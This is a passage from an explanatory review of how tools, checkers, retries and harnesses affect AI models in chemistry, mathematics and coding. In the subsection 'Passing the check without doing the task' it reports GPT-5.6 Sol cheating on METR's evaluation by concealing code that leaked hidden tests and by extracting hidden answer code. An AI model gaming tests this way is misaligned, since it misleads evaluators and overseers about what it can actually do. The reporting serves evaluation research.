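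### Do new capabilities emerge?

Bran and colleagues write that adding tools improves GPT-4's chemistry "and new capabilities emerge". Boiko and colleagues likewise describe Coscientist's capabilities as emerging when a model gains access to research tools. Connecting GPT-4 to RoboRXN and IBM's software gave the combined system abilities that GPT-4 lacked, such as making a compound, but the tools already had most of these abilities. RoboRXN could already carry out syntheses, and IBM's software could already plan them.

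The largest gains that Yu and colleagues report are similar. With tools, GPT-4o only matched the specialised model's score on retrosynthesis, so it need only have passed the question on and copied the answer. The all-or-nothing score also makes the gain look like the sudden appearance of a new skill, because it hides any partial success without tools. When scored on how similar its proposed molecules were to the correct ones, GPT-4o rose from 36 to 78, although unrelated molecules can share enough small fragments to get some credit.

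Bran and colleagues' own checks suggest that tools did not improve GPT-4's understanding of the chemistry. They asked ChemCrow five times for the products of two reactions and an explanation of the difference. The prediction tool helped it find both products every time. But in two runs, GPT-4 misread one product's SMILES string as a molecule with a carbon–carbon double bond, so it explained the difference incorrectly.

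The stronger evidence for a new capability is that the models connected the tools and corrected errors in using them. ChemCrow could start from a request as loose as "an insect repellent", and Coscientist corrected its own robot program. Neither a reaction predictor nor a liquid-handling robot can do that by itself. But part of this ability came from the researchers' design, since Bran and colleagues gave ChemCrow's execution tool a loop that revises rejected procedures.

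David Berkowitz, who directs the chemistry division of the US National Science Foundation, went further, calling the system "far more than the sum of its parts" in Stoughton's article for the foundation, *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*. Taken literally, this means that the tools together add more than the total of what each adds alone, but Boiko and colleagues did not compare different combinations of tools in the robot experiments.

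GPT-4 alone would always score zero there, so comparing against it would add little. A more informative test would compare Coscientist with a version without access to the manual, or ChemCrow with a fixed program that always calls the same tools in the same order. If the fixed program did as well on a wide range of requests, the language model would mainly add convenience.

### Newer models without tools

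Later models need less help with some of the tasks on which chemistry tools produced the largest gains. Runcie and colleagues tested o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, three models from 2025 that reason at length before answering. Without tools, the models gave a correct IUPAC name for 29% to 44% of drug-like molecules written in SMILES. Across all of the study's 816 questions, they scored 50% to 57% at their highest reasoning settings, compared with 3% to 7% for models that answered without such reasoning.

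These scores make Yu and colleagues' 0% baseline for GPT-4o out of date, but they can't be compared directly with the agent's 70% because the molecules and scoring rules were different. Runcie and colleagues accepted any name that software could convert back to the right structure, while Yu and colleagues required an exact match, which can reject a valid alternative name. Still, as with multiplication, models can clearly now do in text part of what once required a tool.

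Language models are still less accurate at chemical name conversion than professional software, which is nearly perfect. In *ChemInsight* (2026), language models converted 29.4% to 56.6% of common names, such as quinine, to the correct SMILES string. They got 44.5% to 78.8% right when converting to IUPAC names.

### Harder tests of chemistry agents

A test that needs only one conversion or prediction mostly measures how well the tool works. In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which an agent also has to choose methods and interpret results. It has 1,078 tasks, from designing molecules to analysing spectra, and provides 75 chemistry tools. It uses simulated robots and published measurements instead of a physical laboratory.

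Liu and colleagues tested 14 models, which did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model. The best, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models gained more from access to tools. The reverse happened on Yu and colleagues' reaction-prediction task, where GPT-4o started lower than Claude and gained more. The different ways the tools were used would explain both results. A weak model can forward a question to a predictor as well as a strong one, but it may not be able to choose the right calculation.

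Agents in Liu and colleagues' tests often ran their tools successfully but submitted results that made no chemical sense. For example, quantum-chemistry software needs the electrons' spin state as an input. If the agent enters the wrong one, the program can still finish and return a plausible energy without an error message.

One set of tasks in the benchmark closely tests the model's own judgement. The agent has a limited number of experiments to find the reaction conditions that give the highest yield. It chooses the conditions for each experiment, and the software only returns the yield that chemists measured under them. The model that ranked twelfth overall did best on these tasks.

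Boiko and colleagues had given GPT-4 a similar task with up to 20 attempts. Its best yields were higher than those of a standard optimisation method, Bayesian optimisation. They measured success relative to the average yield of all possible conditions, whereas Liu and colleagues use a stricter baseline:

score = (*y* − *y*_random) / (*y*_max − *y*_random)

Here *y* is the agent's best yield, *y*_max is the best possible yield, and *y*_random is the best yield expected from the same number of random experiments. Suppose that the average yield is 40%, the maximum is 90%, and 20 random attempts would typically find 80%. An agent that reaches 82% has covered 84% of the distance from the average to the maximum, but it scores only 0.2 on Liu and colleagues' scale, because most of its apparent success would come from having 20 attempts.

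An inaccurate tool can also worsen the results of an agent that could choose well without it. *MADE* (2026) tests agents that search for stable new materials and are limited to 50 queries. One tool ranks candidate structures by their estimated energy. An agent built on GPT-5.1 did better without this tool, and the researchers suggest this is because the rankings could mislead it. Removing the tools that generate candidate structures made only a small difference, since the model's own suggestions were usually reasonable.

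### Biology and physical laboratories

In biology, some recent studies compare the same models with and without tools, but mostly on written answers. *BioTool* (2026) connects language models to 124 biomedical databases and programs. Human evaluators rated answers written with these tools as more helpful, informative and accurate than the same models' answers without them. The tests covered only questions that need a single tool call, not the chains of decisions that a laboratory project requires. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) tests GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 with and without retrieved evidence on questions about databases, protocols, genetic sequences and cloning.

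AI systems do varying amounts of the work in physical experiments. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes ChemAgents, which carried out six multi-step chemistry tasks and then a seventh in a new laboratory. The survey treats this as evidence that the system can execute prescribed tasks, but not as independent confirmation of the products. CRISPR-GPT helps researchers design gene-editing experiments. Co-Scientist, a different system from Coscientist, generates hypotheses. Its published tests included drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, but expert scientists chose which experiments to prioritise and guided the work on cell lines. A good result in such a test supports the hypothesis but doesn't show that the software could have run the experiment.

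*Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* reports that most studies of language models in catalysis research are still demonstrations with narrow tasks, carefully selected tools and substantial human oversight. Gains from tools measured under those conditions may not carry over to a laboratory where no one has selected the right tools in advance.

Written exams are also a poor substitute for testing a system in the laboratory. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* that tested AI agents on designing, running and analysing experiments. Models that did well on questions about the field were not reliably competent at the laboratory work.

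## Checking and retrying over long tasks

When RoboRXN rejected a procedure, ChemCrow read the error message, revised the procedure and submitted it again. The platform acted as a *checker*, a tool that tests a proposed answer. Other checkers include scoring programs, proof assistants and unit tests, which run code and compare its output with the expected result. A checker only has to recognise a solution, which can be much easier than finding one. For example, there are 600-digit numbers that no computer can split into prime factors, but any laptop can multiply two proposed factors and compare the result with the original number.

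### Errors in a chain of steps

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any wrong step ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰, which is about 8% when *p* is 95% and about 61% when *p* is 99%.

A checker can produce this improvement without any change in the model. Suppose it tests every step, never rejects a correct one, and catches a share *d* of the wrong ones, which the model then redoes once. A step now ends up wrong if the checker misses an error or the second try also fails:

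error rate = 0.05 × (1 − *d*) + 0.05 × *d* × 0.05

A checker that catches 84% of errors brings the error rate per step down to 1%. In a 50-step task, the model has to redo only about two steps on average.

The timing of the check matters a great deal. If a perfect checker tested only the finished result, a model with 95% reliability per step would need up to 12 complete attempts, or 600 steps, for the same 61% chance of success. After an early mistake, the model would continue for dozens of steps before the checker could detect it.

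### Retrying until an answer passes

Now take a task that the model gets right only 10% of the time, and a perfect checker that accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. The chance of success within *k* independent tries is

1 − 0.9ᵏ

For 20 tries, this is 88%. The formula is the same as for pass@*k*, but here the user receives the right answer because the checker picks it out.

Without a checker, much of the benefit of generating many answers is lost. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed thousands of answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, to each of 128 problems from the MATH collection. At least one answer was right for 98% of the problems, but choosing the most common answer to each problem gave the right one only about 43% of the time.

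Real checkers also make mistakes. Let *t* be the share of right answers that a checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Iyengar's formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer within *N* tries can then be written as

success = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ), where *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

When a model retries until a checker accepts an answer, the chance of ending with a right answer is the chance that the checker accepts anything at all, multiplied by the chance that an accepted answer is right. More tries can raise only the first of these. If the model is right 10% of the time and the checker accepts all right answers and 5% of wrong ones, an accepted answer is right 69% of the time (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.045)). With up to 20 tries, the user gets a right answer 66% of the time, a wrong one 30% of the time and no answer 4% of the time.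 Unlimited tries would raise the 66% only to 69%.

The same checker is much more useful to a model that is more often right:

| Chance that one try is right | Chance that the first accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |

A checker that rejects right answers does less harm if the model can try again. With only one attempt, it can leave fewer problems solved than having no checker at all. Iyengar examined a software-repair agent that fixed 32.5% of the problems in one attempt. When a second language model screened the fixes and withheld those it considered less than 50% likely to be right, the share fell to 25.1%.

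### When errors repeat

These calculations assume that each try or step is independent. At the opposite extreme, a model always solves 10% of problems and never solves the rest. Its average score is still 10%, but it solves no more problems in 20 tries than in one.

Real models fall between these extremes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every try had an independent 27% chance of success, ten tries per problem would solve 96% of them. Iyengar calculates 61% from the model's success rate on each problem, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Different models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second one. Adding Gemma-7B gained only 1.6 points, compared with the five expected if the two models' failures were independent.

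Checkers repeat their mistakes too. Iyengar studied eight language models that judged answers to another set of mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. A majority vote over nine judgements therefore accepted slightly more wrong answers than a single judgement (53.4% against 50.7%). On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine judgements instead of one raised success by up to 4.8 points.

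An error message is more useful than a bare rejection because it changes the context for the model's next try, which can help the model avoid repeating itself. However, Bai and colleagues' AIME results suggest that models don't often recover this way.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how much retries can improve a weak model's results. They accepted programs that passed the unit tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, then used a much larger set of tests to find which of these were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, even unlimited tries could not match a single try by GPT-4o.

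Iyengar's results on the same exercises seem to conflict with this. Only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's mistakes are probably subtler, but it makes far fewer of them. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. For a weak model that is right 10% of the time, with 1.5% of its wrong programs passing, the figure is about 12%.

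Extra tries can even do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for each correct program and subtracted points for each wrong one that passed the checks. The best number of tries was often below ten, even though they subtracted nothing for computation. Easy problems tend to be solved early, so those left after several failures are mostly hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

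### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Some systems use a checker to guide the search as well as to pick the answer. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which Google DeepMind used to look for large *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of grid points, with coordinates of 0, 1 or 2, no three of which lie on a line. Lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions.

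FunSearch repeats four steps:

1. The software picks two earlier programs from a database, favouring high scores, and puts them in the prompt in order of score.
2. A language model writes a new version. The program's job is to give each point on the grid a priority.
3. An evaluator runs the program and adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. The score is the number of points in the resulting set.
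4. The software discards programs that crash, take too long or give invalid output, and adds the rest to the database.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known in that dimension. Its language model, Codey, had no special training for the problem. FunSearch's results took about a million samples, and only four of 140 runs reached 512 points. At that rate, it would take about 80 independent runs to have a 90% chance of finding a set that size.

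Step 3 returns a graded score, so the software can keep a program that is slightly better than its predecessors. A checker that only tested whether a program had beaten the record would have rejected nearly every one and given no guidance. For this reason, Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving a poor fit for FunSearch.

AlphaEvolve, its successor, revises whole files of code instead of one short function and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, which applies a 1969 method by Strassen twice, takes 49. The evolved programs search for such a method numerically, which can produce one that is only approximately correct, so the evaluator rounds the numbers to integers or half-integers and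 tests whether the method is exact. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

Novikov and colleagues tested the value of building on earlier programs by giving the model the same starting program every time, while keeping the evaluator. Results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and the *kissing number* (how many equal spheres can touch a central one).

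Simple retrying can still match a more elaborate system on some problems. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two plain methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Each method had $20 per problem. One sampled many independent programs from a model and kept the best, which equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other also showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, and it equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. But they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and all three methods did badly on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, where the best of them reached 438 spheres, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget.

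*CodeEvolve* (2025) gives more support to elaborate search. On one problem of packing circles into a square, a naive method needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. On a larger version, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve.

What the evaluator measures can matter more than the search method. On a problem from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem by hand so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482.

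Retrieval can also improve such a loop. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that reads the literature before it proposes programs. This raised its best score from 2.735 to 2.981 on circle packing and from 0.797 to 0.815 on predicting molecular properties.

These methods work only where software can score a proposal. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that complex biology and clinical medicine often lack cheap, clear tests.

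### Proof assistants

A proof assistant such as Lean is close to the perfect checker in the calculation. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so *f* is practically zero and a user can safely let a model try thousands of times. Its error messages identify the step that failed, so the model can keep the rest of the proof.

Two Google DeepMind systems that relied on formal checking, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 of 42 points, in the silver-medal range. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, they took much longer than the contest allows.

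By 2026, a general-purpose model could check its work and retry without being built to do so. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's successes on the AutoformBench panel depended on the model being able to run Lean code.

Lean's guarantee covers the formal statement, which may not mean what the mathematician intended. If someone translates a theorem into Lean and accidentally includes two contradictory assumptions, a model can prove the result in a few lines, because anything follows from a contradiction. The proof is valid but doesn't establish the intended theorem. Mistranslation is a practical risk, since the agent that Zhang and colleagues tested failed to translate many statements faithfully even with a compiler.

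According to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, mathematicians must have either a computer confirm the proof of an AI-generated discovery or an expert certify the result. With a formal proof, an expert still has to read the statement being proved, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

### Software repair

In software, models can run the code they write, but the tests usually cover only some of the ways it could fail. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, contains 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects. For each problem, the model has to change the project's code to pass a set of tests it isn't shown, and those tests decide its score.

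*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using GPT-4 Turbo to solve coding problems. With retrieval alone, software found relevant files and the model wrote a fix in a single attempt. As an agent, the model could search and edit files, run programs and respond to the results. A checker also rejected edits that would have caused syntax errors and prompted the model to try again. The model solved 1.31% of the problems with retrieval alone and 12.47% as an agent.

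The agent's ability to test its work doesn't fully explain its advantage over retrieval, because the agent also spent more. It cost an average of $1.59 on the problems it solved, compared with $0.13 for retrieval, so the same money would buy about 12 single attempts with retrieval. If those attempts were independent and a perfect checker chose among them, they would solve about 15% of the problems, slightly more than the agent did. The true figure would be lower because the model would repeat many of its errors and no such checker was available, but Yang and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

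They did separate the effect of an ordinary command line from that of their special commands on a subset of 300 problems:

| GPT-4 Turbo with | Solved |
|---|---|
| Retrieval alone | 2.67% |
| An ordinary command line | 11.00% |
| SWE-agent's commands | 18.00% |

More than half of the gain came from the command line, which already let the model run code and read the errors. Later designers have sometimes returned to that simpler approach. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line.

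Coding agents have since improved so much that few problems remain unsolved in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Iyengar counted 175 submitted systems and found only 26 problems that none of them had solved. This count combines the results of all the systems, so each one may have solved fewer problems on its own.

We can learn little about the agents from the remaining failures, because many of the tests are faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions, which can make scores too low. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model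 may therefore pass by remembering the published fix, which can make scores too high. Epoch AI has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September 2026.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A faulty checker becomes a bigger problem when a model looks for its faults. The earlier figure of 69% applies when wrong answers pass by accident 5% of the time. If the model finds a trick that gets half of its wrong answers accepted, only 18% of accepted answers are right. More tries also give it more chances to find such a trick. Stroebl and colleagues warn that training can encourage this, because a model rewarded for passing imperfect tests may learn to exploit them instead of solving the task.

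METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

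METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

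The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The first method is METR's usual one. Transformer notes that it puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. This method may be too harsh, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes gives an estimate far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure, and credits the model with work it didn't do.

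METR considers none of the three measurements robust. It judges that GPT-5.6 Sol's software abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the general trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI shared. It also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A different harness could therefore change the time horizon without changing the model's abilities.

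## What the model and its harness must contribute

To benefit from tools, a model has to recognize when one would help, choose the right one, write valid input for it, judge the result, and stop once it has an answer. The harness can take over some of this work, for instance by keeping a record of earlier steps or checking the final result.

### Toolformer's size threshold

Schick and colleagues tested how large a model had to be for tools to help it. They applied Toolformer's training method to four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and to the larger GPT-J. Each could call a calculator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search engine. Tools generally began to help at around 775 million parameters, and the two smaller models scored about the same with and without them. Wikipedia search did help the smaller models, which Schick and colleagues attribute to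 its being easier to use.

Newer models well below that size can use tools with the right training. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes Spanish-language cybersecurity models with 42 million and 260 million parameters. Neither model learned to call tools when the training data had one tool-use example for every 211 others. When it had one for every 21, the smaller model averaged 0.145 on a tool-use test and the larger averaged 0.445. But the larger model's scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.60 over four training runs, and training on tool use left both models' factual-recall scores close to zero. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a 350-million-parameter model could use tools that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote for it.

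Above the old threshold, smaller models can gain more than larger ones. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, tested whether models could find the code that needed changing in 500 SWE-bench problems, without having to repair it. Every model could search for text and read files. In some runs, the models could also search by meaning and follow a map of how parts of the code were connected. These extra tools improved the score for finding the right files by 15.2 points for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 0.8 billion parameters in total, and by 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B.

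The evidence therefore doesn't support a fixed minimum size for tool use. Toolformer's threshold applied to particular models, tools and training data.

### Noticing that a tool would help

Toolformer called tools to some extent on the questions it needed help with, but it called them too rarely. When it made a call only if that was its most probable next token, it used a tool for 40.3% of the incomplete statements in the T-REx test. It got 44.3% of the remaining statements right, compared with 34.9% of the whole set when it could not call tools, so the statements it completed without a tool were apparently easier.

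On another test, WebQuestions, the model called a tool for only 8.5% of questions under the same rule, which raised its score from 18.9% to 19.3%. Schick and colleagues then let the model make a call whenever the token that opens a call was among its three most probable choices. It called a tool for nearly every question and scored 26.3%.

Larger models may be less inclined to try a tool whose purpose they don't know. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) gave models long-division problems and up to 20 tools with meaningless one-letter names. One tool returned the answer, and the others returned "no result". Qwen3.5-2B found the useful tool in 29% of trials, and Qwen3.5-27B in 2%.

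This is less serious than it looks, because the larger model solved 157 of 180 problems without the tools. It had little to gain from using tokens on tools described only as something that might or might not help. When the prompt said that one of the tools could solve the problem, the model's discovery rate rose to 60%.

Qwen3-32B more clearly missed a chance to benefit from a tool. It solved none of the problems by hand, yet found the useful tool only 6% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The model ran with extended reasoning turned off, which may have affected both its arithmetic and whether it tried the tools.

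A separate puzzle from the same study breaks success down further. A model has to open locked doors, either by searching for keys one at a time or by combining two parts into a machine that supplies them. Its chance of success is

*S* = *C* × *R* × *E* + *G*

where *C* is the chance that it collects the parts, *R* the chance that it builds the machine once it has them, and *E* the chance that it wins after building it. *G* is the chance of winning without the machine. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Overall success nevertheless tended to rise with model size, so a test that recorded only success would have missed the difference in how models used the tool.

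### Choosing a tool and writing its input

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found that small models may call plausible but nonexistent tools when the available ones have unfamiliar names. Its remedy, renaming the tools to match names the model already tends to produce, improved scores by up to 17% on two tool-use tests without further training. A poor score can therefore reflect the tools' names as well as the model's reasoning.

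A model must also supply the right inputs in the right format. Larger models generally do this better, but training can remove much of the difference. *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025) gives the accuracy of function calls by models from the BgGPT family before and after training on such calls:

| Model size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion | 50.0% | 78.8% |
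| 9 billion | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| 27 billion | 86.7% | 87.5% |

After training, the smallest model did about as well as the untrained 9-billion-parameter one. *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025) likewise reports that a trained 3-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o on T-Eval, a test of tool-use skills. But a model can make a correct call and still fail to use the result properly.

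### Using what comes back

Bellam separated finding the right code from making use of it. In one experiment, the harness ran a search before the model's first turn and showed the model a result that mixed the code to be changed with irrelevant lines. A control version showed only irrelevant lines. Comparing the two estimates how often a model answers correctly because it has seen code it would not otherwise have found.

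| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with basic search | 8.9% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| Score with all tools | 16.6% | 21.4% | 31.4% |
| Runs in which basic search showed all the relevant code | 27% | 37% | 63% |
| Runs in which all tools together showed it | 51% | 61% | 70% |
| Estimated use of newly shown code | 9% | 24% | 40% |

Qwen3-32B gained little from the extra tools because it already found most of the relevant code without them. It was also the best of the three models at using the code it found. The smaller models gained more because they found much more code with the tools, even though they often failed to use it. In a larger comparison on 1,250 problems, Qwen3-4B with all the tools scored 4.6 points lower than Qwen3-32B with basic search.

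Part of the smaller models' gain came from formatting, because the extra tools printed code locations in the required form and the models could copy them. Formatting doesn't explain the whole gain, since eight of the nine models did worse with a control version that returned random locations in the same format.

### Knowing when to stop

A model can find useful information and still score zero because it never submits an answer. Gemma 4 12B failed to submit in 55% of Bellam's runs, usually because it reached the limit of 30 steps. With basic search, doubling the limit reduced the share of runs without a submission only from 57% to 51%, because the model often kept exploring until its context was full.

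Long programming tasks show the same weakness. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave coding agents two hours to build a program that predicts the condition of machines. They read 100 failed runs by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model small enough for a local workstation. About half were making progress but ran too slowly. About a third were stuck in loops, nearly always because the evaluator kept reporting an empty output and the model never worked out how its program would be run. In 45% of the runs that timed out, the model had not submitted any version for checking.

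A harness can prevent some of these failures with hard limits. Toolformer's harness allowed only one call per input so that the model could not keep calling tools without producing an answer. The limit also prevented the model from looking up today's date and then using it in a search.

### Reinforcement learning with a live tool

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The model can also call a live tool during each attempt. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way with a Python interpreter, using 38,000 mathematics problems. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no separate reward for calling Python.

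For each token, the training software compares the probability under the updated model with the probability when the model made the attempt. If *s* is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and *A* measures how much better the attempt did than expected, training tries to maximise the average of

min(*sA*, clip(*s*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*)

The clip function keeps the ratio within a range around 1, which limits how much one attempt can change the model. Suppose the model started a Python program with a probability of 10% and then got the right answer. If the upper limit is 1.2, the formula gives no further credit for raising that probability above 12%. Bai and colleagues raised the upper limit to encourage the model to explore less common choices.

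The average leaves out the tokens that came from Python. If a program prints 940, the interpreter produced those digits, so the model made no decision to reward or discourage. Including them would also train the model to predict the tool's output, which can differ sharply from the model's own writing and make training unstable. The output stays in the context, so the model can still learn how to respond to it.

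A reward for the final answer covers every part of tool use at once, but it gives little information about which part went wrong. A model that runs a useless program and then guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that uses Python well. Bai and colleagues found that a fixed limit on tool calls could push training towards a narrow set of habits, so they raised the limit gradually from two rounds of calls to four.

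The trained model did much better than similar models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning in text only:

| Test | Best of three text-only models | Trained with Python |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 81.2% | 86.4% |
| AMC 2023 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 15.4% | 29.2% |
| OlymMATH | 11.3% | 31.6% |

The largest gains came on the hardest tests, as they did when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct used code without this training. But the text-only models had different training data and methods, so the gap doesn't isolate the value of Python. The training also doesn't seem to have enabled the model to solve many new problems, since the untrained model with Python beat the trained one when given enough attempts. Training probably helped the model use the tool successfully more often.

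Reinforcement learning can also teach one model to make tools for another. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write tools this way. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with those tools than with its own, and its score on a difficult set of mathematics problems about tables rose from 0.7 to 38.8. When the tool writer's reward came instead from a 350-million-parameter model, the tools did best on kinds of problems seen in training but worse on unseen ones.

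### Plans and checks in the harness

Besides passing on tool calls, a harness can supply a plan before the model starts and check the result at the end. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, measured these additions separately on simulated customer-service tasks, such as processing returns and changing orders.

With the same model and tools, a task-specific plan raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points compared with shuffled policy text of the same length, so at least part of the gain came from the content of the instructions, not their length. The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4 points. The plans were prewritten for each task, so the result doesn't show that models can make equally good plans for themselves.

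For the final check, the same model reviewed up to eight recent messages without access to the order database. It rejected 61% of wrong results and 17% of correct ones. If every result it didn't reject were accepted, 58% of accepted results would be correct, up from 40% before the check. The check cost less than one cent per task, but it came too late to reverse a mistaken refund or cancellation.

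### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which a model must discover the rules and goals by acting. Because a discovery in one step may matter many steps later, how the harness handles memory can make a great difference. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter.

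The Standard harness lets the model write notes and decide which of them to carry forward. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (*compaction*). *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes the adapter as specific to OpenAI.

The run with the adapter scored higher than the Standard run but cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the adapter run also used a lower reasoning setting. However, retained reasoning and compaction changed together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

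An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also very sensitive to these settings, scoring 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test and 38.3% in OpenAI's own set-up. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped older parts of the conversation as it grew. OpenAI trains its models to work with that reasoning still in the history, so the official test conditions differed from those Sol was trained for.

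The difference was large enough to change a ranking, because Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% was higher than Sol's official score but lower than Sol's score in OpenAI's set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not a harness built to solve the benchmark. He acknowledges that using different settings for different providers can make comparisons unequal, and wants both settings and costs reported clearly.

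Astra's 62.7% is the right score for comparing it with other models because the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. Astra scored 99.9% with memory features that other models did not have in their tests. But even the 62.7% doesn't isolate the model from its harness, since it depends on how well Astra takes notes. A customer who will use Astra with retained reasoning and compaction may learn more from the 99.9%.

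### Specialist toolkits for a model with a shell

A *shell* is a command line through which a model can run programs, edit files and install software. A strong coding model with a shell can often write or download what it needs, so a specialist toolkit may add less.

Chen and colleagues tested this on their machine-health tasks. The 24 datasets cover equipment such as bearings, batteries and aircraft engines, and the finished program has to make predictions for machines or operating conditions that the agent has not seen. The score is

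*S* = 100 × max(0, 1 − *E*/*B*)

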